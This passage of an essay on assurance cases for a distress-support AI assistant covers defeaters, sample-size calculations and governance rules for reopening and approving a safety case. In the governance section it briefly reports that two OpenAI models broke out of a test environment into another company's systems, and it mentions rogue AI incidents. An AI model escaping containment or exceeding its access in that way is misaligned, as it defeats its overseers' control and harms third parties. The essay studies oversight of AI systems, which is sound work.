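If the components are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives the exact chance that all of them are true. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives a minimum for that chance whether or not they are independent, because the sum never understates the chance that at least one component is false. The two methods nearly agree when confidence is high but can differ widely when it is low. Barrett and colleagues gave the seven components of their cyber-misuse fragment illustrative probabilities between 60% and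 90%. The product was about 17%, and the subtraction gave −50%, which they rounded up to zero.

The same fragment needed 99.3% confidence in each component to reach 95% overall. Suppose the company's argument also had seven components at that level, and O lowered confidence in one of them to 90%. The product method gives

0.993⁶ × 0.90 ≈ 0.86

and the sum of doubts gives

1 − (6 × 0.007 + 0.10) ≈ 0.86

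The fall from 95% to only 86% depends almost entirely on the 90% figure chosen for conversations of more than 200 turns. That figure is a guess because the company has no evidence about conversations that long, and the calculation doesn't add any. If the company had guessed 50%, overall confidence would have been between 45% and 48%.

These scores can also rise when the argument gets worse. If the company deleted one of the seven components, perhaps the one about whether the assistant refers people in danger to human help, confidence would rise from 95% to nearly 96%. Bloomfield and Rushby recognise this effect, and answer that the shortened argument would no longer be deductive, so engineers should reject it before calculating anything. They suspect that earlier methods also performed poorly because they neglected soundness. They cite a study in which Graydon and Michael Holloway examined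 12 proposals for quantifying confidence and got implausible results from all of them by slightly altering the inventors' own examples.

For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby reserve confidence scores, strictly speaking, for arguments that are already sound and closed. Barrett and colleagues accept this restriction and say a probability is meaningless when attached to any claim above an open defeater. A manager can't answer O by pointing out that confidence is still 86%, because that figure would describe the argument only if the company had already dealt with O. Bloomfield and colleagues do allow rough scores for an open case to guide where more work is needed, but they attach little significance to the absolute values.

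### Ranking defeaters when there are too many

Strict rules are practical only if reviewers can keep up. Suppose the company's staff attach 40 doubts a month to the safety case but can resolve only 10. The case will never close, and people will soon stop treating an open case as a warning. The rules would then fail at their main purpose, which is to make a contested argument impossible to overlook.

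Barrett and colleagues offer a method for deciding which defeaters to investigate first. It has three steps:

1. Begin with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, such as a challenge to a reasoning step.
2. Continue with those that, if sustained, would require the most extensive changes to the argument or the system.
3. Give each remaining defeater a score and take the highest first.

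The score is

(W₁ × probability + W₂ × impact) / (W₃ × effort)

Probability is the estimated chance that investigators will sustain the defeater. Impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if they refuted it. Effort is the work needed to determine whether the defeater should be sustained or refuted. All three are numbers between 0 and 1, and the team chooses the weights W₁, W₂ and W₃ in advance.

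Barrett and colleagues apply the score to two defeaters in their cyber-misuse fragment. One is evidence that new kinds of cyberattack have gone undetected for many weeks. It scores 1.38, with a probability of 0.75, an impact of 0.08, an effort of 0.6 and all weights set to 1. The other is evidence that people ignore a shutdown protocol when under pressure to keep the system running. It scores 0.85 because it is less likely to be sustained, has less impact (0.03) and takes more work. The team should therefore investigate the undetected attacks first.

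The formula's inventors want a team with few resources to be able to give effort more weight, but W₃ can't do this because it divides every score by the same number, which never changes the order. They don't mention this flaw. To make effort count for more, a team would have to raise it to a power, for instance by dividing the score by effort squared. Impact also has little effect on the ranking. In their example, it is at most about a tenth as large as probability, and the order would be the same if both impacts were zero. Barrett and colleagues notice the difference in scale and recommend testing how the ranking responds to different weights.

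For a system already in service, the more serious omission is harm. Suppose the company also has a doubt about phones. Its testers typed on laptops, whereas most users type on phones, and the assistant might misread their shorter messages. The company makes these estimates:

| Defeater | Probability | Impact | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1: long conversations | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.74 |
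| Typing on phones | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 3.1 |

The doubt about phones comes first because it takes little effort to check. That order is sensible if the check takes an afternoon, but with 20 such doubts in the queue, D1 could wait for weeks while about 200 long distress conversations take place every month. Barrett and colleagues want to reduce people's exposure to harm by finding serious problems quickly, but the formula doesn't include how many people are exposed or how badly the system could hurt them.

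The second step has the same weakness. P would probably require a new hazard claim, and so a change to the argument's structure, whereas O might require only new tests, so the method would put P first. P may deserve priority because a message could lead to violence, but the amount of rewriting a defeater requires doesn't show how urgent it is. Taking structural problems first makes sense while a team is building a safety case, because it avoids wasted work. Once people are using the system, the company should first compare the harm each defeater could allow in the time needed to resolve it. The cards that Gohar and colleagues propose already have fields for severity and frequency, which would give a rough estimate of that harm.

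Even a perfect ranking would change only the order of the work, not the amount, because any unresolved doubt leaves the top claim unsupported, whatever its rank. To close the case, the company has to attach fewer doubts, by recording only those that give a credible reason to doubt a premise, or resolve them faster, by treating related ones together. Barrett and colleagues assume for their score that defeaters are independent, but they recognise that one evaluation may settle several. A single set of tests with real users' phones, ages and conversation lengths might resolve a dozen doubts about S1.

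## The evidence that closes a reopened case

Defeater D1 keeps the company's safety case open because no test ran past 20 turns, about 2% of distress conversations run past 200, and the assistant may fail more often in those. The company can close the case in any of four ways, and each needs a different kind of proof:

- Refute the defeater. The company shows that D1 is false, and the original argument stands unchanged.
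- Revise the argument. The company stops relying on the contested premise and supports the claim in another way, usually with new evidence.
- Change the system or narrow the deployment. The company removes the circumstances that D1 describes and shows that they are really gone.
- Accept a residual risk. The company leaves D1 unanswered and explains in writing why its likelihood and consequences are tolerable.

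Refuting D1 would take a lot of testing. D1 is the claim that the assistant is more likely to fail in long conversations, so the company would have to show that long conversations are about as safe as short ones. The original tests support a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 in short conversations. To show the same for long ones, the company would need about 3,000 test conversations without a failure, each at least ten times as long as the longest original test.

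H1 only limits the overall rate of seriously harmful replies to 1 in 500, so long conversations could be a good deal more dangerous than short ones without breaching it. The company can therefore revise the argument so that it no longer depends on D1 being true. It narrows S1 to the claim that the 3,000 tests represent short conversations, adds a new set of tests for long ones, and combines the two rates in a calculation block.

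### How many long conversations to test

The overall failure rate is at most (1 − w)b + wc, where w is the share of long conversations, and b and c are upper bounds on the failure rates in short and long ones. For now, suppose that all conversations except the 2% resemble the original tests. With no evidence about long conversations, c is 1 and the bound is

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 1 ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1%, ten times what H1 allows. To bring it down to 0.2%, the company has to show that c is no more than about 5.1%. If it tests n long conversations and none contains a seriously harmful reply, the 95% upper bound on c is the value at which (1 − c)ⁿ = 0.05. That gives n = 58. If long conversations made up 10% of the total, c could be only 1.1%, and the company would need 271.

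These numbers guarantee only 90% confidence in H1, because either of the two bounds could be wrong. Using 97.5% bounds for both raises the guarantee to 95%, and the company then needs 91 clean long conversations at the 2% share.

Suppose the company tests 60 long conversations and one contains a seriously harmful reply. The observed rate is under 2%, and H1 is probably true. But the 95% bound on c rises to about 7.7%, and the overall bound to about 0.25%, so H1 remains unsupported.

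The company should fix the number of long conversations before testing. If it plans on 58 and extends the test to 92 only after seeing a failure, an assistant right at the limit gets two chances to pass, and passes about 7% of the time instead of 5%. The company should perhaps plan on a larger number from the start, such as 92, which allows one failure, because even an assistant that fails in only 1 of 100 long conversations, well within what H1 permits, has a 44% chance of at least one failure in 58.

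### Reliability bounds when use differs from the tests

Nuclear engineers face the same problem with the software that shuts down a reactor. Engineers tested the protection system at Sizewell B, a British power station, with 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim that it fails at most once in 1,000 demands. The usual calculation for such tests assumes that the mix of demands in testing matches the mix in operation. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) worked out what a developer can claim when the two mixes differ.

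They divide demands into classes. Let pᵢ be the share of class i in actual use and nᵢ the number of tests of that class, all without a failure. Then, with confidence 1 − α, the overall failure rate is at most

max (pᵢ / nᵢ) × ln(1/α)

where the maximum is over all the classes and ln(1/α) is about 3 for 95% confidence. The result depends entirely on the class with the fewest tests relative to its use. For the company, that class is long conversations, and 0.02/n × 3 falls to 0.002 when n reaches 30.

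Thirty tests are far fewer than 91, although both numbers give 95% confidence in the same claim. Adding two bounds allows for the possibility that the company was unlucky in both sets of tests at once. Bishop and Povyakalo instead consider the two sets together and look for the most dangerous system that would still have at least a 5% chance of passing every test. An assistant that never failed in short conversations would breach H1 only if it failed in more than 1 of 10 long ones, and it would then have at most about a 4% chance of passing 30 long tests. Spreading the failures over short conversations as well would make a clean record even less likely, because there are 3,000 tests of those.

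| Share of long conversations | Two 95% bounds added | Two 97.5% bounds added | Bishop and Povyakalo, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 58 | 91 | 30 |
| 3.6% | 103 | 162 | 54 |
| 10% | 271 | 411 | 150 |

The middle row uses the highest share that seemed plausible after allowing for errors in the software that recognises distress. The company shouldn't test only 30 conversations, because that leaves no margin if the share is slightly above 2%. With 58 clean conversations, H1 would hold at any share up to about 3.9%.

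The joint method also works well with additional classes. If untested conversations of 21 to 200 turns made up 10% of the total, the company would need 150 clean conversations of that length, but it would not need any more of the longer ones.

Bishop and Povyakalo show how sensitive a claim can be to a rare class. In their example, 3,000 clean tests across five classes support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but only six of those tests cover the rarest class, which makes up 0.2% of demands. If that class grew to 10.2%, the bound on the failure rate would rise to about 5%, or 4% by an exact calculation. An earlier formula by Ehrenberger gives only 0.2% for the same case, so a developer who used it could badly understate the risk. Bishop and Povyakalo recommend adding tests of rare classes in advance. If the company had anticipated that length would matter and included sixty long conversations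 in its original test plan, the bound would have stayed at 1 in 1,000 even with long conversations making up 2% of use.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula requires that every conversation belong to exactly one class, that the developer know each class's share of conversations, that tests within a class be independent and typical of it, and that a reliable judge catch every failure. It also applies only if no test fails. Bishop and Povyakalo note that engineers in the nuclear industry correct the software after any failure and test it again from scratch.

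A reactor protection system meets most of these conditions. It resets after each shutdown, so one test can't affect the next, and it is easy to see whether the reactor shut down. A harmful reply is harder to recognise, particularly when the harm builds up over 200 turns and no single message looks bad. The company would do well to have clinicians read whole conversations.

The test conversations must also resemble real ones. If engineers wrote 58 long conversations, or had a language model play the user, D1 would return as a doubt about whether invented conversations represent real ones. The company's own logs are a better source, and they gain about 200 long distress conversations a month. Clinicians could grade a random sample of these without exposing anyone to further risk. The sample would still miss conversations the software failed to flag, so someone would have to look for those separately.

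But real conversations may not be independent. If 58 of them came from 12 people, and the assistant treated each person similarly each time, the company would have closer to 12 independent observations than 58. Twelve clean observations support only a bound of 22% on c, which puts the overall bound at about 0.54%. Sampling one conversation per person helps but gives less weight to people who return often. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers a more general remedy, with conservative bounds for an assessor who suspects that test outcomes are correlated but can't specify how.

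### Changing the assistant

If the tests show a failure rate as high as 1 in 5 in long conversations, H1 is false and the company has to change the assistant, the deployment or both.

The company could train a new version of the model to behave better late in a conversation. The 3,000 original tests were run on the old version, so the company would have to start testing again. By Bishop and Povyakalo's formula, about 1,500 conversations without a failure would be enough to support H1, provided that 30 of them were long and long conversations still made up 2% of usage. Even if the new version failed in only 1 of 5,000 conversations, whatever their length, it would have about a one in four chance of failing at least once in those 1,500.

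Retraining may not help either. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) warn that developers of machine-learning systems can't assume that attempts to remove defects reduce the failure rate. Repairs may just make it go up and down.

A more limited change preserves more of the evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest adding a runtime monitor, software that detects a dangerous condition during operation and prevents its effects. If a monitor checked the assistant's replies only after turn 20, shorter conversations would be unchanged, and the 3,000 tests would still count. The company would need to run new tests only on longer conversations, with the monitor on.

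### Showing that a restriction holds

Alternatively, the company could end distress conversations at turn 20 and limit the top claim to conversations up to that length. It would still have to show that longer distress conversations have stopped before the case could close.

U3, the recorded limit on length, allows 1 in 4,000 distress conversations to run past 20 turns. To show with 95% confidence that the true share is no higher, the company needs about 12,000 distress conversations with no breach, which would take five weeks of use. It also has to check conversations that its software doesn't flag, because the software recognised only 60% of long distress conversations and would miss 107 of the roughly 267 that occur each month. If the cut-off depended on the same software, those 107 would continue past 200 turns, when the limit allows only 2.5 a month.

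Users may also get round the restriction. Someone whose conversation ends at turn 20 can open another, paste in a summary and carry on. Each conversation would then satisfy U3, but the whole exchange would be as long as before. The company should count how many people return within an hour or so and treat linked conversations as one.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes a comparable check on a safety barrier that must disengage a machine-learned perception system on demand. The barrier would be validated if it failed to disengage the system no more than twice over at least ten taxi operations. The measurement stays as first specified even when engineers modify the barrier during operation. Fixing the measurement in this way would also stop the company from redefining a "conversation" to make its restriction look effective.

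A cap on conversation length can cut off a person in distress, which is a hazard, so the company also needs a hazard claim for the cap, with its own evidence. The company might find that the cap is more dangerous than the long conversations it prevents.

If the cap is safe enough, the company might raise it to 40 turns, then 80, as experience accumulates. Bishop and colleagues give a mathematical basis for such gradual expansion and apply it to self-driving vehicles. Suppose a developer is 90% confident before release that a vehicle has no dangerous design fault. After a period without a mishap, the developer can be about 94% confident that five times as much further operation will also be free of mishaps. If the fleet is growing steadily, that further operation takes less time because more vehicles are on the road. After a year without a mishap, the developer could have this confidence about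 the next year and a half or so, instead of the next five years.

Their model assumes that the vehicle and how it is used stay the same, and that there are no mishaps, since a single mishap destroys the confidence. Neither assumption fits the assistant. Each higher cap allows longer conversations, so a good record at 20 turns doesn't show that 40 is safe. H1 also tolerates up to 20 seriously harmful replies a month, and nobody would start out 90% confident that there will be none. The company could still expand in stages, but it should test conversations of each new length before allowing them.

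### Accepting a residual risk, and whether acceptances add up

The company may decide that some doubts aren't worth resolving. Bloomfield and Rushby sort them by risk, which they define as likelihood multiplied by consequences:

- A significant doubt exceeds the threshold for concern by itself. The developer can't accept it and has to eliminate it or reduce the risk.
- A minor doubt falls below the threshold. The developer may accept minor doubts of a given kind only if their number and combined severity also stay below it, which Bloomfield and Rushby call being manageable.
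- Negligible doubts stay below the threshold even when there are many of a similar kind.

One proposal is for experts to initially set the threshold and estimate the risks as best they can. The estimates needn't be exact if they fall well below the threshold.

The company can't accept D1 in this way, because without tests of long conversations the worst case is about 210 seriously harmful replies a month, and H1's limit is 20. After 58 clean conversations, the company might reasonably accept a smaller doubt, such as whether clinicians reading transcripts miss an occasional harmful reply.

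Some doubts should not be left unresolved, however unlikely they seem. Bloomfield and Rushby say that a developer who suspects a reasoning step is wrong should investigate it, because correcting one step may force changes in others. The objection that an average failure rate can hide harm concentrated in a few people is a doubt about a reasoning step, so the company should fix the argument.

Small accepted doubts add up and can quickly use up the allowance for doubt. By Bloomfield and Rushby's sum-of-doubts reasoning, the chance that the top claim is false is at most the sum of the chances attached to the remaining doubts. If each accepted doubt has a 0.5% chance of making the top claim false, ten could contribute up to 5% and forty up to 20%.

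Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from software checking. An automated tool raises many alarms it can't settle, and people review each one. One mistaken review might leave a bug that rarely causes trouble, but the bugs left by many such reviews could together cause failures unacceptably often. The developer should then use a better tool instead of accepting each review individually.

The status of the top claim does not show how accepted risks accumulate. Under the Assurance 2.0 rules, an accepted defeater has no more effect than a refuted one, so a case with forty acceptances closes the same way as a case with none. The company therefore needs to keep a separate running total of accepted risk and should set a ceiling for it before anyone proposes the first acceptance. Otherwise each new risk will look small next to the ones already accepted.

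### Which parts of the case can stay

A safety case can be reopened without being rebuilt. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a safety case should contain both the evidence available now and a plan for adding more. For each doubt, the case's author writes rules stating how much confidence (unknown, low, moderate or high) each combination of evidence would justify. For a sorting routine, code inspection and tests might justify moderate confidence that it has no defect, and adding a formal proof would raise this to high. The rules can also include evidence that makes a doubt more credible, such as reports of misbehaviour in field trials.

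One of their examples resembles the company's problem. An air traffic control system has to detect when two aircraft are using the same identification code. Part of the evidence comes from simulations, which may not cover enough operating conditions. Basing the simulations on real operations gives only low confidence that they cover enough conditions. Adding an analysis showing that they cover the identified hazardous scenarios raises that confidence to high. The analysis was unavailable, so confidence in the broader claim that controllers would detect duplicate codes in time couldn't be high either.

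Diemert and colleagues don't give a rule for deciding what to keep after a surprise, but their structure suggests one. The developer has to re-examine every branch that relies on the contested premise and can keep the rest. The company can keep the result of the 3,000 tests as support for the failure rate in short conversations, but it has to replace the original S1 and the step from the tests to H1.

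It should also check where else the case relies on the same hidden assumption. D1 doesn't affect H2, the claim about referring people in danger to human help. But if the tests behind H2 were equally short, the assistant might fail to make referrals late in a conversation without the tests showing it, and H2 would need its own defeater. It should also recheck S0, the claim that no other hazards matter, because some hazards, such as a person gradually withdrawing from friends, may appear only over many hours.

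*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) shows how to give old evidence partial credit in a new context, where the usual choice is to keep all of it or none. In its example, an autonomous vehicle has driven safely in winter and is about to drive in summer. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous, since adverse situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises that minimum to 89.9% and replaces about 120 summer scenarios.

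The method depends on having good reason to think the new context is no worse. The company has reason to suspect that long conversations are worse, so the short tests can't replace any long ones. The method might work for the doubt about phones, if the company had grounds for thinking that typing on a phone makes conversations no riskier. Even then, the gain would be limited, because the assessor's initial beliefs limit how high confidence can rise. In the vehicle example, adding still more winter scenarios would barely raise it.

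Keeping too much is also a danger. Diemert and colleagues cite the inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Everyone involved in the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the fleet had flown for 30 years, and the work became largely a formality. After months without a known disaster, the company's staff could easily treat D1 the same way.

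### Whether resolving a defeater restores confidence or raises it

Safety engineers disagree about what the company gains by resolving D1. Diemert and colleagues, who follow the eliminative tradition, hold that each resolved doubt increases confidence. If the original reviewers raised twelve doubts and eliminated them all, Goodenough and colleagues would write the result as the Baconian probability 12|12. Recording D1 changes it to 12|13, and eliminating D1 changes it to 13|13, which looks like progress. Bloomfield and colleagues instead hold that refuting a doubt cancels it and leaves the original argument "unscathed".

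The disagreement depends partly on the starting point. Confidence rises compared with the open case, but whether it ends up higher than before anyone thought of D1 depends on how the company resolved D1. On Good's confirmation measure, H1's score fell from 2.3 to 0.3 when the company took long conversations into account. If the company then finds 58 long conversations without a failure, the score rises to about 2.5 on the same assumptions.

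Suppose instead that the long conversations never happened, and only seemed to because a software fault counted each turn many times. D1 would be false, and the score would return to exactly 2.3. The company would have cleared up a false alarm without learning anything new about the assistant. The Baconian count would be 13|13 in either case, so a reader couldn't tell from it whether the company had found new evidence or corrected a mistake.

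The count still has some value as a record of how thoroughly people have challenged the case. Bloomfield and Rushby don't use it to measure confidence, but they want their software to report how many defeaters developers and assessors have examined, as a sign of diligence. A case that has survived many serious objections deserves more trust than one nobody has questioned, but that trust depends on how serious the objections were, which a count doesn't show.

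D1 also gives the company a reason to doubt the original review, and resolving D1 doesn't remove it. The reviewers failed to ask about conversation length, a fairly obvious feature of a conversation, which is some evidence that they overlooked other things. The company may end up more confident about long conversations than it was about conversations in general before release, but less confident in the review that approved the assistant. Another search for unstated assumptions would address that doubt better than more tests of long conversations.

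### What the record should retain

Keeping a refuted defeater on file is simple, because the argument it attacked is still there. But after a revision, a reader who finds D1 beside the new S1 may not understand what the problem was. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest either describing the original problem and its solution next to the defeater, or rewriting the investigation to show why the defeater fails against the new argument.

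The company should also keep the original S1, the dated test plan, the graded conversations and every failure, including any in tests it abandoned. Without the plan, nobody could tell whether the company chose 58 conversations in advance or stopped when the results looked good. If the company accepts a risk, it should record the estimated likelihood and consequences, its reasons for tolerating them, the running total at the time and who approved the decision.

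The most useful thing to record may be the point at which the resolution no longer holds. Fifty-eight clean conversations support H1 only while the share of conversations running past 200 turns stays below about 3.9%, so the company should record that figure as a limit on use. Conversations of 21 to 200 turns need their own limit, based on how many the company tests.

If the shares keep changing, the company may have to keep testing. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) combines monitoring of the mix of inputs with new tests of each class. A developer can hold the estimated risk constant, which may take an unlimited number of tests, lower it gradually with a fixed number, or combine the two. If the share of long conversations rose from 2% to 10%, the minimum number of clean long conversations would rise from 30 to 150. The company can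 prepare by grading a few more every month, before the limit forces it to reopen the case.

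## Who decides to reopen a safety case and who signs it off

Once an engineer attaches D1 to the company's safety case, the top claim is unsupported, but the assistant keeps talking to people in distress until someone with authority over it intervenes. The company has to decide who may raise a defeater, who declares the case open, what happens to the assistant while it is open, and who accepts the case when it closes again. It would do best to decide these things before release, because a manager who has just heard about O also has an interest in protecting the product.

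### Who may raise a defeater

A data analyst found O, and the employee who reads 300 conversations a month is most likely to find P. Neither needs to have worked on the safety case. People outside the company may notice a problem even sooner, such as a former partner who has never used the assistant but receives a threatening message. These are good reasons to let anyone raise a concern. But a single unresolved doubt reopens the case, so if the public could add doubts directly to the argument, any user could put the company's approval in question.

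The company can get most of the benefit by letting anyone report an observation but having trained staff write the defeaters. A safety engineer then has to turn each observation into a defeater or write down why it isn't one. If the engineer wrongly refuses, the case stays closed when it should be open, so the person who reported the observation should be able to appeal to someone outside the engineer's team. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for misalignment, meaning unintended model behaviour. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, any employee can flag such behaviour for investigation and ask the company to disclose it, but technical staff decide whether to disclose it.

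European rules also encourage reports from outsiders. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and these duties were in force by September 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025). The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) helps providers show that they comply. To address systemic risks, which are roughly those on the scale of a whole society, its signatories will monitor their models after release. Suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and watching public forums for patterns of use. Signatories will also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. If the evaluators keep to certain conditions, signatories may not retaliate against them and normally may not delay publication for more than 30 business days.

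The invented company's assistant might fall outside the Code, because 20 seriously harmful replies a month may not amount to a systemic risk. Still, the Code has the closest existing equivalent to a rule for reopening a safety case.

Employees with the right to object may still keep quiet. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, resigned in 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his explanation in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Robinson thinks that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough, and that specific rules or new laws won't be enough to fix this unless the companies' culture changes too.

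A company can make objecting easier by making it somebody's job. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Bu Shuqing's Chinese news report on these guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes a "dissent report", in which a second team member looks for holes in the safety case and independently estimates the risk. The training team has to respond. A dissenter who writes before a product's release can't know how people will use it, so the company with the assistant should commission a new report every few months and give its author the latest usage data.

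### Who declares the case open

The product manager understands the assistant best but is also responsible for its revenue, and a committee may not meet for weeks. To avoid relying on anyone's judgement, the company could have the case reopen automatically whenever use exceeds a recorded limit. If the trigger were four distress conversations running past 20 turns in a month, chance alone could reopen the case about three times a year, even with use within U3's limit. With a threshold of eight, that would happen about once in 20 years, and O would still reopen the case immediately. But P exceeds none of the limits, so the company also needs someone who can reopen the case.

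The Code suggests that this decision could go to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who supports and monitors risk management and isn't also responsible for research or product development. Having such an executive is among the conditions it lists for satisfying the commitment on responsibilities. By contrast, under OpenAI's July 2026 reorganization, the company's safety teams would answer to a vice president of research and safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. OpenAI's chief research officer said that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and products. That is a reasonable argument for involving safety staff in research, but a weaker one for having the same executive oversee research and decide whether a doubt should interrupt it. OpenAI may have another executive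 who meets the Code's condition.

Signatories to the Code submit a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them, and it includes a detailed justification for accepting the model's risks. They must update it if they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification "has been materially undermined". Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions that the provider listed in advance as invalidating the justification has come about.
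- The model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed or will change materially.
- The model's use, or the way people build it into other systems, has changed or will change materially.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or near miss.
- New developments materially undermine the relevance of the tests to the real world, or otherwise suggest that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate.

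"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a low threshold, much like a credible doubt in Assurance 2.0. O would meet it as a change in use, and if the company had listed U3 among its invalidating conditions, O would also fall under the first example. Listing conditions in advance is valuable because the company would otherwise have to decide whether the change was "material" when it least wanted the answer to be yes.

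An update requires a full new assessment of the risks. The deadlines depend on what has happened:

| Event | Deadline under the Code |
|---|---|
| The provider learns of grounds for an update | Finish the update within a "reasonable amount of time" |
| The provider deliberately changes a model on the market | Finish the update before releasing the change |
| The model is among the provider's most capable on the market | Update at least every six months, with exceptions |
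| The provider confirms an update | Give the AI Office access within five business days, or up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim report |
| The model's involvement led to a person's death | Report within 10 days of becoming aware of it |
| The model's involvement led to serious harm to a person's mental or physical health | Report within 15 days of becoming aware of it |

These rules are weaker for changes in use than for changes in the model. A provider can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have stayed the same, even if people now use it for something different. The general duty to respond to reasonable grounds for doubt still applies, but only a provider that monitors how people use the model will discover those grounds. The five-day deadline also starts late, because an update is "confirmed" only once it has the approvals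 that the provider's own procedures require. Unless there has been a serious incident, the AI Office may therefore first hear of the doubt after the provider considers it resolved.

Once its high-risk rules apply, the AI Act will also require providers of systems in high-risk uses to monitor them after release and repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change to the system that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects its compliance or alters its intended purpose. Longer conversations with an unchanged assistant do not modify it, so monitoring might reveal O without requiring a new assessment.

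METR, which evaluates frontier AI models, offers developers a template in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The template draws mainly on the Code and has sections on updating reports and allocating responsibility. But even a detailed framework usually leaves it to the developer to declare that a threshold has been crossed. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models may have crossed a threshold at which OpenAI's own policy called for a temporary pause in their development, but the experts had no power to make that declaration themselves.

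Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting that policy in August, during a pause in some of its work. Rules may well need rewriting after such an incident, but a company that changes its standard of acceptance while a case is open could close the case by lowering the standard. The company with the assistant should judge the reopened case by the standard in force when the case opened, unless the new one is stricter.

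### What happens to the assistant in the meantime

The company can leave the assistant as it is, restrict it or suspend it.

Leaving the assistant running is easiest to defend when the doubt is weak or the service is valuable. Most people in distress have short conversations, to which D1 doesn't apply, and the assistant refers those in acute danger to human help. Employees would also hesitate to record doubts if every one stopped the product. But D1 would have blocked approval if a reviewer had raised it the day before release, and treating the same doubt more leniently a month later gives the company a reason to find doubts after release rather than before.

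Suspension avoids that inconsistency. It suits a training run, because a pause delays the developer and costs it money but doesn't leave any user without help. Suspending the assistant would be drastic. The company can't reliably suspend it only for people in distress, because its software misses too many of their conversations, so it would have to suspend the assistant for everyone. Some of the people behind 10,000 distress conversations a month might then turn to a worse product or to nobody.

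Some restrictions do much more harm than others. Suppose 10% of distress conversations last from 21 to 200 turns and 2.7% last longer, and that seriously harmful replies come only after turn 200. Ending every distress conversation at turn 20 would cut off about 1,270 conversations a month to make 267 of them safer. If the assistant fails in 1 of 5 of the longest conversations, this cap would prevent about 53 seriously harmful replies, but it would still do more harm than good if more than 1 in 24 of the people cut off suffered equally serious harm as a result. If the assistant fails in 1 of 50, the break-even point is 1 in 240. A cap at turn 200 would prevent the same harmful replies and interrupt only 267 conversations.

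The company will rarely know these rates when it has to choose, so much depends on who bears the burden of proof. A company that may continue until someone shows that long conversations are dangerous has little reason to hurry its tests. But requiring it to stop until it shows that they are safe could deprive thousands of people of a useful service over a trivial doubt. The burden of proof should stay on the developer after release, as it was before, though the developer can reasonably ask to prove less than that long conversations are safe. To keep the assistant running for three weeks, it only has to show that the risk over those three weeks is tolerable, taking into account how an interruption would affect users.

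The Code also seems to place the burden on the provider. Signatories will proceed with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. If the risks "are not determined to be acceptable", they will restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", which leaves room for a mild restriction. Read literally, that condition covers a model whose risks nobody can currently show to be acceptable. This reading is more convincing than the one a provider might argue for, that its earlier determination stands until a new one replaces it. The Code's recitals call for interpreting it in the light of its aim of assessing and reducing risk, and an old determination gives little assurance when the provider has reason to think that its justification has failed.

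In August 2026, OpenAI adopted a strict rule for pausing training and evaluations in which capable models use tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming to light. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

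The September guidelines extend this approach to safety cases. As Bu describes them, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The company also has to start a plan for pausing every affected run when a problem such as a newly found security hole may invalidate the safety case, even if nobody has confirmed that it does.

An equally strict rule would be wrong for the assistant, but the company can still make a short argument for the interim period. Suppose the tests that will close the case take three weeks. About 187 long distress conversations will take place in that time, and H1 would allow 14 seriously harmful replies over the same period. The company can do two things at once:

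1. Clinicians read 12 recent long conversations within two days. If the assistant failed in 1 of 5, they would have only about a 7% chance of finding no seriously harmful reply.
2. A counsellor follows each flagged distress conversation that passes turn 200, after telling the user, and takes over if necessary. The software flags about seven a day.

The software fails to flag 40% of long distress conversations, so the counsellor would miss about 75 in three weeks. Even if 1 in 5 of these contained a seriously harmful reply, which a clean reading would make unlikely, there would be about 15 such replies. At 1 in 50, there would be one or two. This is a decent argument for continuing with supervision for three weeks, but a poor one for continuing indefinitely.

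The permission should expire, because otherwise an emergency measure can easily become the normal way of running the product. If the case is still open on day 30, the company could automatically impose the cap at turn 200 unless its board agrees to another fixed period. The one-month deadline in Clymer and colleagues' example safety case serves the same purpose.

### Who accepts the closed case

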